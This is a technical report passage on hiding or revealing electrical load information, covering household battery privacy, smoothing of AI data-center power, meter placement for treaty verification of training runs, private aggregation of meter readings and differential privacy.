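For each reading, let X be the home's demand, Y the energy drawn from the grid and S the battery's charge beforehand. The charge afterwards is S + Y − X. Li and colleagues define leakage as the mutual information between the full sequence of readings and the full sequence of demands, together with the starting charge, divided by the number of readings. The controller may act at random and may use everything that has happened so far. If each demand is independent of all the others, the lowest possible leakage is

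J* = min I(S − X; X) = min [ H(S − X) − H(S) ]

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. The minimum is over all probability distributions for the battery's charge, S, with S independent of X. The quantity S − X is the charge that would remain if the battery alone met the whole demand, and it determines which readings are physically possible. A larger battery can spread its charge over more levels, so S − X carries less information about X.

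In the smallest case, demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the battery holds 0 or 1 unit. Without a battery, each reading equals the demand and leaks 1 bit. The best policy is to flip a coin between drawing 0 and 1 unit from the grid whenever the battery allows either.

| Demand | Battery before | Reading | Battery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | 0 or 1, by coin flip | Empty if 0, full if 1 |
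| 0 | Full | 0 | Full |
| 1 | Empty | 1 | Empty |
| 1 | Full | 0 or 1, by coin flip | Empty if 0, full if 1 |

If the battery is equally likely to be empty or full, S − X is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of entropy in S leaves a leakage of 0.5 bits per reading, the figure that Li and colleagues give. More generally, if the battery is empty with probability p, leakage is 1 − h(p)/2, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Leakage is lowest when p is one half, because h(p) is then at its maximum of 1 bit.

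The table gives another way to calculate the same answer. To an outsider, each reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it carries 1 bit of uncertainty. To somebody who knows the demand and the charge, half of the readings are certain and the other half are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The difference is 0.5 bits. It stays the same for every later reading because, whatever the outsider has seen, the battery is still equally likely to be empty or full.

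This is a limited improvement. An observer can guess the demand correctly 75% of the time from a single reading, which gives only about 0.19 bits of information. The rest of the 0.5 bits comes from comparing readings over time, because the battery's charge links each reading to the next.

The controller needs randomness to hide the load. Suppose it always charges an empty battery and always discharges a full one. An observer can then tell the battery's charge from each reading, and can work out what the home used between two readings from the change in charge. Leakage therefore returns to almost 1 bit, even though each reading is unrelated to the demand at that moment.

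Larger batteries reduce the leakage further. Li and colleagues consider a home with six identical devices, each on at random half the time. Without storage, a reading leaks about 2.33 bits. A battery that can run five devices for one interval reduces this to 0.46 bits, and one that can run six reduces it to 0.38. For demand that varies continuously and evenly between zero and a maximum, a simple policy leaks about 0.72/B bits, where B is the battery's capacity divided by the most the home can use in one interval, so doubling the battery halves the leakage. At B = 10 the policy leaks 0.072 bits, while the proven lower limit is 0.007, so a better policy may exist. The limit is above zero for any finite battery.

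These results assume that the battery has no losses and that demands don't depend on one another. Real appliances violate the second assumption, since a kettle that is on now will probably still be on a second later. For cases where each demand depends on the one before, Li and colleagues provide a method for computing the best policy, but no simple formula.

An AI facility fits the model even less well than a home. A training run's power cycle is highly regular, so successive readings are far from independent. The model also assumes that the observer already knows how demand behaves in general and wants to learn what happened at each moment, whereas a host would mostly want to hide the general behavior, such as the iteration time. The best policy for independent demand would not hide that behavior, because it produces readings with the same statistics as the true load. The bound of 0.5 bits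 therefore can't be used to estimate what a battery could hide at a data center.

### Why AI sites smooth their power

Data-center operators have a separate reason to even out their power draw. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes a power trace from a large training job. The job's power draw fluctuates mostly at 0.2 to 3 hertz, close to frequencies at which parts of the grid naturally oscillate. Long transmission lines resonate below about 1 hertz, neighboring generators between 1 and 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 hertz up. A load that fluctuates at one of these frequencies can build up a much larger oscillation, and prolonged resonance can crack a turbine shaft.

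In January 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that continued until operators disconnected the unit. The disturbance was about 200 megawatts at its source, and Choukse and colleagues expect that the synchronized swing in a large training job's power use could be much greater.

Sudden changes are a second problem. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace for a 40-megawatt cluster whose power fell at up to 194 megawatts per second when a fault interrupted training. A modern 200-megawatt gas turbine may be able to change its output by only half a megawatt per second. NVIDIA estimates that generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

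Utilities can respond with two kinds of limit. The first restricts how fast a site's power may rise or fall and how much it may fluctuate in the short term. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 draft from Alberta's grid operator that sets the allowed rate of change as a share of the site's contracted capacity. The second restricts fluctuations within a range of frequencies. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 hertz may contain at most 20% of the total energy of all fluctuations.

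That range includes all the frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches for signs of training. A grid operator could require a host to suppress the signal that a verifier wants to detect, in which case a smooth power trace would not be evidence of bad faith.

### Smoothing with extra work

A site can smooth its power use without a battery by keeping the chips busy when they would otherwise pause. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that watches each chip and starts meaningless matrix multiplications when its activity drops. Firefly could hold a chip at full power while slowing training by less than 5%. But it wasted energy, its constant monitoring occupied other processors, and a fault in the extra work could spread to the training job.

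NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a similar function built in. The operator sets a minimum power level, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip stays at the minimum after its work ends. Choukse and colleagues simulated this function on their recorded trace with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, and energy use rose by 10.5%. Because brief peaks can reach 110% of rated power, power could still fluctuate by about 20%. The function alone could not satisfy a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

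Extra work also interferes with the energy accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. The meaningless multiplications use energy too, so a verifier who estimates computation from energy use would count them as part of the job unless the host declared them and the verifier could check the claim.

### Smoothing with a battery in the rack

Storage avoids most of this waste by charging while the chips exchange data and discharging while they compute. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a power supply that works this way, sits between a rack and the rest of the building's power system, and needs no change to the training software. The active-filter paper covers the electrical design of the same prototype, which can power a load of up to 10 kilowatts.

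Capacitors and an inductor absorb the fastest changes, and a battery handles those lasting longer than a fraction of a second. The control rule makes the power drawn from the grid move toward the rack's actual demand at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

dG/dt = β · (R − G)

G is the power from the grid, R is the rack's demand, and β is 0.1 per second in the prototype. If the demand of a rack at full power suddenly drops by 80%, grid power falls at first by 8% of full power per second, then more slowly. After 30 seconds, it has fallen about 95% of the way to the rack's new demand.

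Jensen and colleagues tested the prototype with a programmable load that reproduced recorded traces, including one from Choukse and colleagues. The power drawn from the grid never changed faster than the design limit of 10% of rated power per second. They also measured a small training job on an old two-GPU server and compared the prototype with software that ran extra work. The software used roughly a fifth more energy, largely because it needed to warm up before training began.

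The parts for the 10-kilowatt prototype cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. Jensen and colleagues calculate that this would add less than 1.25% to the price of a GB200 rack. Battery wear also looks manageable, since the prototype uses less than 1% of its battery's capacity in normal operation. An aging model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years with one measured trace and about ten with a trace with deeper swings. These are projections for a prototype, and nobody has yet reported how thousands of such units would perform together at a working site.

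### Seconds of storage and hours of storage

Suppose a hypothetical facility draws 100 megawatts for two-thirds of a second, then 70 megawatts for one-third, in a repeating cycle that averages 90 megawatts. To keep the meter at that average, a battery must supply 10 megawatts for two-thirds of a second and then absorb 20 megawatts for one-third. In each cycle, the battery releases 6.7 megajoules, or about 1.9 kilowatt-hours, and then absorbs the same amount.

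The home battery that McLaughlin and colleagues simulated stores three times as much energy, but it could not smooth the facility's load because it delivers only about 7 kilowatts of the 10,000 required. The expense of fast smoothing comes from the power required, not the energy stored. If the storage returns 90% of the energy it takes in, the facility loses about 0.7 megawatts on average, or less than 1% of its consumption.

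If the job stops and the facility's power falls by 60 megawatts for an hour, storage would have to absorb 60 megawatt-hours to keep the meter reading constant. That is more than 30,000 times as much as for one cycle. Hiding the same drop for a day would take 1,440 megawatt-hours.

| Change in the load | Energy the storage must handle |
|---|---|
| One training cycle of about a second | 1.9 kilowatt-hours |
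| Sudden drop of 80 megawatts, limited to 10 megawatts per second | 222 kilowatt-hours |
| Drop of 60 megawatts for an hour | 60,000 kilowatt-hours |
| Drop of 60 megawatts for a day | 1,440,000 kilowatt-hours |

The second row uses a formula from Jensen and colleagues, in which the minimum storage is the largest change in power divided by β. A limit on the rate of change that is ten times stricter therefore needs ten times the storage. Choukse and colleagues, who tested storage only in simulation, reason similarly. They consider fast fluctuations easier to filter than slow ones. They think storage large enough to smooth the start and end of a job is hard to justify because those events are rare, and they recommend letting the chips' own controls handle them.

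Equipment makers divide the work in the same way. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that supercapacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly but store little energy, can cover short bursts but not minutes. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes capacitor shelves inside racks as mature technology for periods from milliseconds to seconds, and assigns anything lasting minutes to batteries that serve the whole facility. A site may not need to buy all of this equipment just for smoothing. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports a finding that the backup power supplies that protect against outages can also smooth AI loads cost-effectively. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes using a battery and a supercapacitor together to target the frequencies at which the local grid is vulnerable.

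In both homes and AI facilities, an affordable battery hides brief changes in power use but not the overall pattern. This only partly protects a resident, because the pattern can still reveal when the house is empty, and a thief may care more about that than about when the kettle is on. A facility's host gets nearly all the protection it could reasonably ask for, because its legitimate secrets are in the brief changes.

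### Where the meter sits

The detail in the power readings that reveals the iteration time also contains the verifier's best evidence of training, so a filter that hides the iteration time weakens that evidence. None of the work on grid smoothing or household batteries considers a treaty meter, so the consequences for one are inferred from both bodies of work.

Smoothing may not erase the line completely. In the invented facility, EasyRider's rule would reduce the 30-megawatt swing to a ripple of about 0.7 megawatts. It would reduce slower fluctuations less, leaving roughly a third of one that repeats every 22 seconds, which is about the spacing of the largest dips in the trace from Choukse and colleagues. Since a fixed filter reduces the line and the background around it by nearly the same factor, a sensitive meter might still detect the line unless noise from the meter or from unsmoothed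 equipment covered it. Suppressing even part of the frequency band lowered detection in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, but nobody has tested their tracker on a load smoothed by a rack battery.

A meter therefore records the original load only if it sits between the storage and the chips. If one large battery serves the whole facility, a single meter between the battery and the halls would record the unsmoothed total. If the storage is in the racks, every meter upstream of them records power that is already smooth, so the verifier would need a sensor inside each rack, which would cost more and expose much more of the host's technical detail.

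Engineers have good reasons to prefer storage in the racks. Choukse and colleagues point out that it shields the building's power equipment from the swings, and that the failure of one unit barely affects the total. Jensen and colleagues add that a site can install it gradually as it buys more racks. If a treaty only placed a meter at the facility input, the meter could lose most of its signal as operators upgraded their equipment, even if none of them meant to evade the treaty.

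An agreement would therefore have to specify the meter's position relative to the storage, as well as its reading rate, and let inspectors examine the storage itself, including backup batteries. Capacity matters most because it sets a firm limit on what the storage could disguise. A facility with 222 kilowatt-hours of storage could cover a 60-megawatt change for about 13 seconds, so any longer change of that size would appear at the meter. Inspectors who had confirmed the capacity could rely on that limit without knowing how the host controlled the battery.

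Meters on both sides of the storage would allow a further check. Over a day, their energy totals should differ only by the storage losses and the change in stored energy. A larger difference would suggest an undeclared load or power source between them. The invented facility uses about 2,160 megawatt-hours a day, and 222 kilowatt-hours is only 0.01% of that, so errors in the meters and the loss estimate would limit what the check could detect.

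Moving the meter doesn't help when the chips smooth their own power use, because the chips themselves draw the steadier load. The verifier would then have to know the host's power settings and confirm them by watching the chips run a known job.

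## Adding loads together before release

A battery disguises a home's load before the meter records it, while aggregation leaves the load unchanged and releases only the total for a group of homes. A utility can do much of its work with totals, such as forecasting a neighborhood's demand or looking for theft by comparing the homes' combined readings with those of a meter at the local substation. A facility meter at an AI site also reports a total for thousands of chips, so one might expect it to protect the host in the same way.

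### Obtaining a sum without its parts

A trusted company could collect every reading and pass on only the totals. Giaconi and colleagues object that this just moves the trust problem from the utility to the company. *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid* (Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2011) avoids the need for such a company by having each meter add a random number, called a mask, to its reading before sending it. The masks sum to zero across the group, so they cancel out in the total.

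In the lowest-overhead of the four versions, every pair of meters agrees on a secret key when the group forms. For each new reading, both meters feed the key and the reading's serial number into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random to anyone without the key. One meter adds this number to its reading and the other subtracts it.

In this invented example with three homes, numbers wrap around to 0 at 10,000, like a car's odometer. Real meters would use a limit of about 4.3 billion. Homes A and B share the mask 4,127, A and C share 7,350, and B and C share 2,268.

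| Home | Reading (watts) | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | +4,127 + 7,350 | 1,777 |
| B | 1,200 | −4,127 + 2,268 | 9,341 |
| C | 500 | −7,350 − 2,268 | 882 |
| Total | 2,000 | 0 | 12,000, which wraps to 2,000 |

The utility learns that the three homes together draw 2,000 watts. It learns nothing about home A from the number 1,777, because each possible reading could have produced that number with a different, equally likely mask.

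The meters need new masks for every reading. If home A's meter reused its masks after someone switched on a 2,000-watt kettle, the number it sends would rise by 2,000 to 3,777, and the utility could detect the kettle from the increase. Every meter also has to report, because otherwise some of the masks don't cancel. Without home C's number, the other two add up to 1,118 instead of 1,500.

Kursawe and colleagues tested this version with 100 simulated meters. Setting up the keys took about 1.4 seconds per meter, and each later mask took less than a thousandth of a second. The masked readings were four bytes long, no longer than ordinary ones. A manufacturer also put the method on real meters, which needed less than a second per reading. This version needs less computation than the other three, but it has to run inside a trusted meter. The others can run on a customer's own equipment, which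 would produce a proof that it had followed the rules.

Masks don't protect a home's reading if the other homes in its group share theirs with the utility. If homes B and C did so, the utility could subtract their readings from the total to find home A's. Kursawe and colleagues therefore suggest that meters keep a tamper-evident record of who is in the group, so that customers can discover whether the utility has filled the rest of their group with meters it controls.

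Kursawe and colleagues credit Garcia and Jacobs with introducing private aggregation of meter readings in 2010. Garcia and Jacobs used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier scheme, for instance, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

Enc(300) × Enc(1,200) = Enc(1,500)

Whoever holds the key could still decrypt the individual readings, so encryption alone isn't enough. Giaconi and colleagues describe a protocol that also splits each reading into random shares, one for every meter in the group. In a group of three, Home A might split its 300 watts into 4,100, 2,500 and 3,700, which add up to 10,300, or 300 if totals wrap around at 10,000. Its meter keeps one share and encrypts each of the others so that only the intended meter can read it. The utility combines the encrypted shares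 meant for each meter without decrypting them and sends that meter the result. The meter decrypts it, adds the share it kept, and returns the sum. The utility adds these sums to get the group's total.

The number of encryptions grows with the square of the group's size, so a hundred homes would need 9,900 for every reading. Masking needs 100 short messages once the keys are in place.

### How well a total hides one home

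Even if cryptography hides every individual reading, the readings can still be visible in the total if the group is too small. Suppose each home draws 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and the homes vary independently. The variances add, so N homes draw N kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of √N kilowatts. That is 10 kilowatts for 100 homes, or 10% of the average total, and 100 kilowatts for 10,000 homes, or 1%. A 2-kilowatt kettle is a fifth of the standard deviation for 100 homes but a fiftieth for 10,000, so it is harder to detect in the larger group.

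Britain's Energy Networks Association, an industry body, concluded in 2015 that combining the readings from just two meters would give customers enough privacy. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017), in *Two Is Not Enough*, doubted this. If one home's resident works days and the other's works nights, for example, each home's activity shows up in the total while the other home is quiet.

Buescher and colleagues tested group sizes with a guessing game. An attacker receives the full power traces of two homes for one day. A referee secretly picks one of the two, adds its trace to those of other homes, and shows the attacker only the total. The attacker then guesses which of the two homes the total includes. The researchers measure success as the advantage over random guessing, which is 0 for an attacker who is right half the time and 1 for one who is always right.

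Their best attack looks for peaks in each trace and checks whether the total has a similar shape around them. They played the game 5,000 times for each group size, mainly with 15-minute readings from 707 American homes.

| Homes in the total | Advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 92 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 258 | 0.10 | 55% |

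The attack's advantage falls roughly in line with the square-root rule. It was 0.5 with 23 homes, so a group four times as large should halve it to 0.25, and the measured value was 0.20.

Taking readings less often did little to help. The attacker still had an advantage of 0.5 with two homes read only once every four hours, and in groups of ten or more the reading interval made only a small difference. Longer intervals help more against appliance detection because they blur short events, but the attacker in this game only needs to match the general shape of a day.

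The attacker could sometimes detect single appliances too. Buescher and colleagues gave the attacker two versions of one home's trace, with and without a particular appliance, and asked which version was in the total. The attacker could detect an electric furnace in groups of more than ten homes. An appliance's maximum power draw best predicted whether the attack would succeed.

The attacker in the game already knows a home's exact trace for the day, which is more than most utilities would know. When Buescher and colleagues gave the attacker only one trace and asked whether it was in the total, the advantage fell but remained substantial for groups of up to 20. In other ways the real danger is greater than in the game. The game covers a single day, whereas a utility collects data for years, and the attacks were simple. The scores are also averages, so a home with unusual habits would be easier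 to find.

### Subtracting one total from another

Even a large group gives no protection if the utility can get totals for two groups that differ by only one home. If 20 homes draw 18.4 kilowatts, and 19 of them draw 17.1 kilowatts at the same moment, the remaining home draws 1.3 kilowatts. Masks don't prevent this, because both totals are legitimate answers.

Kursawe and colleagues found that their own design can expose the power use of a resident who opts out. Suppose one resident refuses to take part to protect their privacy, while a substation meter records the whole street. The utility can subtract the participants' total from the substation reading, which leaves that home's power use plus any losses in the cables. The resident then has less privacy than the neighbors who took part. If several residents opt out, the utility learns only their combined use.

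When a home joins or leaves a group between readings, the change in the group's total gives only a rough estimate of that home's demand, because the other homes' demand changes too. An observer can improve the estimate by comparing many readings from before and after. Keeping groups fixed or adding random noise to each total limits this problem.

Totals from many groups can also reveal the average for one kind of member. Kursawe and colleagues simulated a million homes of two types, divided into 1,000 groups of 1,000. Given only each group's total consumption and the number of homes of each type in it, a standard linear regression recovered the average consumption of each type with negligible error. Utilities would welcome this, since it lets them study things like the effect of a new device without seeing any single home's consumption. At an AI company, however, the average power of one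 type of job might be a secret.

### The 15/15 rule

Regulators have tried to address these concerns with a simple test, the 15/15 rule. It lets a utility release a total without customers' consent only if the total covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of the energy. Elevate, an energy nonprofit, traces the rule to a 1997 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission and notes that its details vary by state. California has separate rules for some users of energy data, so the 15/15 thresholds may not apply to every release there today. For example, according to a tariff filing, the utility PG&E bases its rule for researchers, local governments, and state and federal agencies on a later commission decision, 14-05-016.

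The 15% limit excludes groups that have enough members but in which one member uses too much of the total. Suppose 14 homes use 500 kilowatt-hours a month each and a bakery uses 5,000. The group has 15 members, but the bakery accounts for 42% of the total, so anyone who knows roughly what a home uses can estimate the bakery's consumption. The utility could release a total that included the bakery only if the group also had at least 57 such homes.

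Fifteen similar homes would pass both of the rule's tests, but in Buescher and colleagues' game, an attacker with 15-minute readings would guess right more than 75% of the time. Elevate's version of the rule doesn't specify a reading interval, and a monthly total reveals far less than a month of 15-minute totals.

Applying the rule at an AI site first requires deciding what counts as a customer. If all 10,000 chips in a hall work on one training run, the total load has only one contributor, because the run is what the host wants to keep secret. Counting each chip as a customer would make the hall seem to pass easily.

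### Loads that rise and fall together

The square-root rule depends on loads varying independently. Real homes don't quite do so, because a cold evening makes many people turn on the heating at once. If every pair of loads has the same correlation ρ, and each load's standard deviation equals its mean, the variation of the total relative to its average is

√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

| Correlation between loads | Variation of 100 loads | Variation of 10,000 loads |
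|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% |
| 1 (in step) | 100% | 100% |

A correlation of just 0.01 removes most of the benefit of the larger group. With perfect correlation there is no benefit at all.

The power draws of chips in a synchronized training run are almost perfectly correlated over each cycle, so adding them together doesn't hide the run's rhythm the way adding homes together hides each home's routine. If each chip's draw falls from 1 kilowatt to 0.7 while it exchanges results, the total for 100,000 chips falls from 100 megawatts to 70. The drop is 30% for any number of chips.

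### One large run or many separate jobs

At a single AI site, the wiring adds up the loads before they reach the facility meter, so nobody needs masks to obtain the total. When one run uses most of the power, as in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the total is nearly the same as that run's own trace, so combining it with the other loads gives the host little privacy.

Many separate jobs would hide one another better. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, give a formula for two jobs whose power swings by the same amount A at the same frequency:

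A_total² = 2A² · (1 + cos φ)

Here φ is the offset between the two jobs' cycles. The combined swing is 2A when the jobs are in step and zero when they are half a cycle apart. The average of A_total² over random offsets is 2A², so the typical swing is about 1.4A, which matches the square-root rule.

Zhu and colleagues used this effect to smooth the power of a simulated data center that drew about 15 megawatts. Its training jobs ran in cycles of about one second. When each job started as early as possible, total power had a standard deviation of 0.93 megawatts. Delaying each start by a random time of up to four seconds cut this to 0.55, and choosing the delays with an optimization program cut it to 0.49. The optimized delays averaged 2.2 seconds, which is trivial for a job that runs for hours.

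This benefit may not last at a real site. If every iteration varied independently by 10%, as in Ko and Zhu's model, two jobs would lose their original alignment within about a minute. Their power swings would then combine at random, whatever their starting times. The method also can't smooth a single synchronized run, since that run's chips have to stay in step.

If 100 equal, unrelated training jobs each swing by 30%, their total would typically swing by about 3%. Jobs with different cadences would still produce separate lines in the spectrum. About 16 lines of the width that Kimpson and colleagues assume would fit side by side in the range of training cadences, so a facility meter could probably distinguish a handful of large jobs. With a hundred jobs, the lines would overlap and start to resemble the broad fluctuations of inference. This estimate is the report's own extrapolation from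 the properties of a single line, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The power use of inference behaves more like that of a neighborhood. Kimpson and colleagues note that when M independent copies of a model serve users, their combined fluctuation grows only with √M. But they simulated a single large copy, so a large training run might stand out more clearly at a site with many independent copies than it did in their tests.

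### When training and inference share chips

Jobs on shared hardware are not independent, because one job can keep another waiting. Majumder, Yu and Xie studied how this affects a data center's total power in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026). They simulated a site where user requests got priority and batch jobs, including training, used whatever chips were left. Their data came from 98,000 batch jobs at a computing center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They kept the number of chips and the overall workload fixed, and changed only the share of the workload that was inference.

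Total power often varied least when the site ran a mixture of inference and batch jobs. A batch job can wait in a queue until user demand falls and then fill the gap. Inference rose from midday into the evening while batch work declined, so the total was flatter than either part. This smoothing was strongest at busy sites. It was weaker when batch jobs could pause only at long intervals, because they responded slowly to free capacity.

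Short-term ramps, the changes in power from one 15-minute period to the next, followed a different pattern. At busy sites they were largest for a mixture of user requests and batch jobs, and smaller at either extreme. User requests have to be served immediately, so sudden changes in demand pass almost directly into power use, and batch jobs offset them only partly. The effect is weaker near full capacity, where a burst of requests can't raise power much further.

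Majumder and colleagues left out cooling, batteries and backup generators, all of which could change what a meter records. The jobs at an academic computing center may also not be representative of those at a leading AI company. The study looked at changes over minutes and hours, so its results don't bear on the once-a-second training cycle.

The findings still matter for a verifier who relies on slow readings or energy totals. A flat total doesn't mean the work behind it is steady, since training can expand every night as user demand falls. A host that wanted to hide training could run it during those hours, and the total would look like that of a well-managed site. A competitor, meanwhile, might learn from the ramps how the host's customer traffic changes over the day.

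### Several campuses in one total

A host might offer to report only the combined power of several campuses. Masks would be useful because no single cable carries the whole load. They could also let rival companies contribute to a national total without revealing their readings to one another. But the meters would have to be trustworthy. Kursawe and colleagues point out that dishonest participants can shift consumption among themselves without changing the sum.

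Suppose a host has ten campuses that draw 100 megawatts each, and one of them devotes all its power to a training run whose draw swings by 30 megawatts. The swing is 30% of that campus's power but 3% of the combined total. The verifier might still detect it with fast, synchronized meters, since a narrow line in the frequency spectrum can stand out even when it is weak. But the total would not show which campus the swing came from. If one run spanned all ten campuses and their power swung in step, the swing would be 30% of the total.

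Adding loads together weakens energy accounting more. Suppose the verifier can predict each campus's power from the declared jobs with a standard error of 5 megawatts, and one campus secretly uses an extra 20 megawatts.

| What the verifier sees | Error in the prediction | Size of the hidden load |
|---|---|---|
| The one campus | 5 MW | 4 standard errors |
| All ten, with independent errors | 16 MW | 1.3 standard errors |
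| All ten, with the same error at each | 50 MW | 0.4 standard errors |

A hidden load that is obvious at one campus is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the total. The last row may be the most realistic, because a wrong assumption about the energy each operation needs would affect every campus with the same chips.

Household aggregation has a milder version of this problem. Giaconi and colleagues warn that a utility that sees only totals has trouble finding local faults. The utility can still send a technician to check the street. A treaty inspection is likely to be slower and more contentious, and if an alarm could refer to any of ten campuses, inspectors have a weak case for entering a particular one.

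Adding loads together protects a host best when the total covers many unrelated jobs of similar size, none large enough to concern the verifier. It is least suitable for an agreement that limits individual runs, because a violation would be a single run whose load is hidden in the total.

One compromise would be to release only the combined total until a detector raises an alarm, and then let the verifier ask for totals of smaller groups. The verifier could ask for the total of five of the ten campuses and obtain the total of the other five by subtraction. By halving the group each time, it would need at most four requests to find the source of a persistent signal. The search would also expose that campus's trace, so the host's privacy would last only until the next alarm. The single-window test of Kimpson and colleagues would raise three false alarms a day at one facility, and a detector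 with that rate would soon expose every campus.

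## Adding noise with a formal privacy guarantee

Adding enough random noise to each total can stop a utility from finding one home's demand by subtraction. *Differential privacy* defines mathematically how much noise is enough.

### The definition

Two datasets are *neighboring* if they differ only in what one protected party contributed, such as one home's readings. Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a noisy output. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighboring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

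P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one home's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.72, and at ε = 5 it is 148.

Acs and Castelluccia (2012), in *DREAM*, translate ε into an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question about one person, their chance of answering correctly is at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. This limit applies even if the attacker knows everyone else's data, provided people's data are statistically independent.

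The usual way to meet the definition for a total is the Laplace mechanism. It depends on the *sensitivity*, which is the most that one protected party can change the total. The mechanism adds noise x from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1/2λ) · e^(−|x|/λ), with λ = sensitivity/ε

The noise's density falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from zero. So if one home shifts the true total by the full sensitivity, the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

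Suppose 1,000 homes draw 1 megawatt in total, and no home can draw more than 10 kilowatts. For ε = 1, λ is 10 kilowatts. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 · λ, or about 14 kilowatts, which is 1.4% of the total. For 100 homes with the same average draw, it would be 14% of the total.

The utility has to base the 10-kilowatt limit on something fixed in advance, such as the main fuse rating. If it used the largest reading instead, one faulty meter could multiply the noise for everyone. The noise must also be large enough to protect the heaviest user, so lighter users get more protection than they were promised. A home that never draws more than 2 kilowatts, for example, has an effective ε of 0.2.

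### How readings use up the budget

Each new reading gives an observer another chance to learn about the same home, and the budgets add up. If every half-hourly total has ε = 1, a day of 48 totals has ε = 48. The factor e^48 is about 7 × 10²⁰, so the guarantee for the whole day is worthless.

The utility could instead fix a budget of 1 for the whole day. The noise then has to cover the largest combined change one home can make to the 48 totals. For a home that drew 10 kilowatts all day, that change would be 480 kilowatts. If the utility can rely on a daily limit of 60 kilowatt-hours per home, the combined change is at most 120 kilowatts.

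| Guarantee | Noise in each total for 1,000 homes | Homes needed to reduce the noise to 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 for each reading | 14 kW (1.4%) | 1,000 |
| ε = 1 for the day, with a limit of 10 kW per home | 679 kW (68%) | 48,000 |
| ε = 1 for the day, with a limit of 60 kWh per home | 170 kW (17%) | 12,000 |

Experience with real household readings also suggests that a useful daily profile requires a group of thousands of homes. Smoothing the noisy totals helps somewhat without weakening the guarantee, which covers anything an observer calculates from the output.

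Over long periods, the budget lasts longer under a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows for rare failures by adding a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. The total ε then grows roughly with the square root of the number of readings when each reading has a small budget. For example, a year of half-hourly readings at ε = 0.01 each comes to 175 by simple addition, but to about 8.7 with a δ of one in a million. However, the noise for ε = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 1.4 megawatts, so the group would need 100,000 homes to keep the noise at 1.4%.

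Some uses of the data tolerate noise better than others. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* (2018) finds large differences between three forecasting methods. A linear regression still gave useful forecasts when the risk of re-identifying a household was below 60%, compared with 50% for a random guess. A 60% risk would correspond to an ε of about 0.4 by Acs and Castelluccia's formula.

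Bills are harder to protect because they concern a single home. *Differentially Private Smart Metering* (Hale, Barooah and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to individual customers' data and works out limits on how far a bill can deviate as a result. The deviation could be large. If a home's own half-hourly readings carried the noise in the first row of the table, its monthly energy total would have a standard error of about 270 kilowatt-hours, compared with the 720 that an average home in the example uses.

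### Making the noise without a trusted company

If a trusted company collects the readings, it can add the noise to the total. Without such a company, each meter could add the full noise to its own reading, but the noise in the total would then grow with the square root of the number of meters. For 1,000 homes, the noise would reach about 450 kilowatts, or 45% of the total.

Acs and Castelluccia avoid this by splitting the noise for the total among the meters. Each of the N meters draws two random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/N and scale λ and adds their difference to its reading. The N differences sum to exactly the required Laplace noise. One meter's share is usually far too small to hide that home's power use, so the meters also encrypt their readings with masks that cancel in the total.

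If some meters fail or belong to the utility's accomplices, their shares of the noise may be missing, so the other meters have to add more. Protecting a group against the loss of half its shares makes the average error 50% larger when no shares are missing.

A dishonest utility could also overstate the group's size. If it told 100 meters that they belonged to a group of 1,000, each would add too little noise, and the noise in the total would have about a third of the intended standard deviation. Acs and Castelluccia suggest fixing the group size or publishing a signed certificate for every member.

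Acs and Castelluccia tested the scheme on 3,000 simulated homes, with a reading every ten minutes and ε = 1 for each reading. In groups of 100, the average error was 13% if the homes were grouped at random and 7% if they had similar daily consumption. Similar homes need less noise because the largest load in the group is closer to the average. They assumed that the meters had the value of this largest load in advance.

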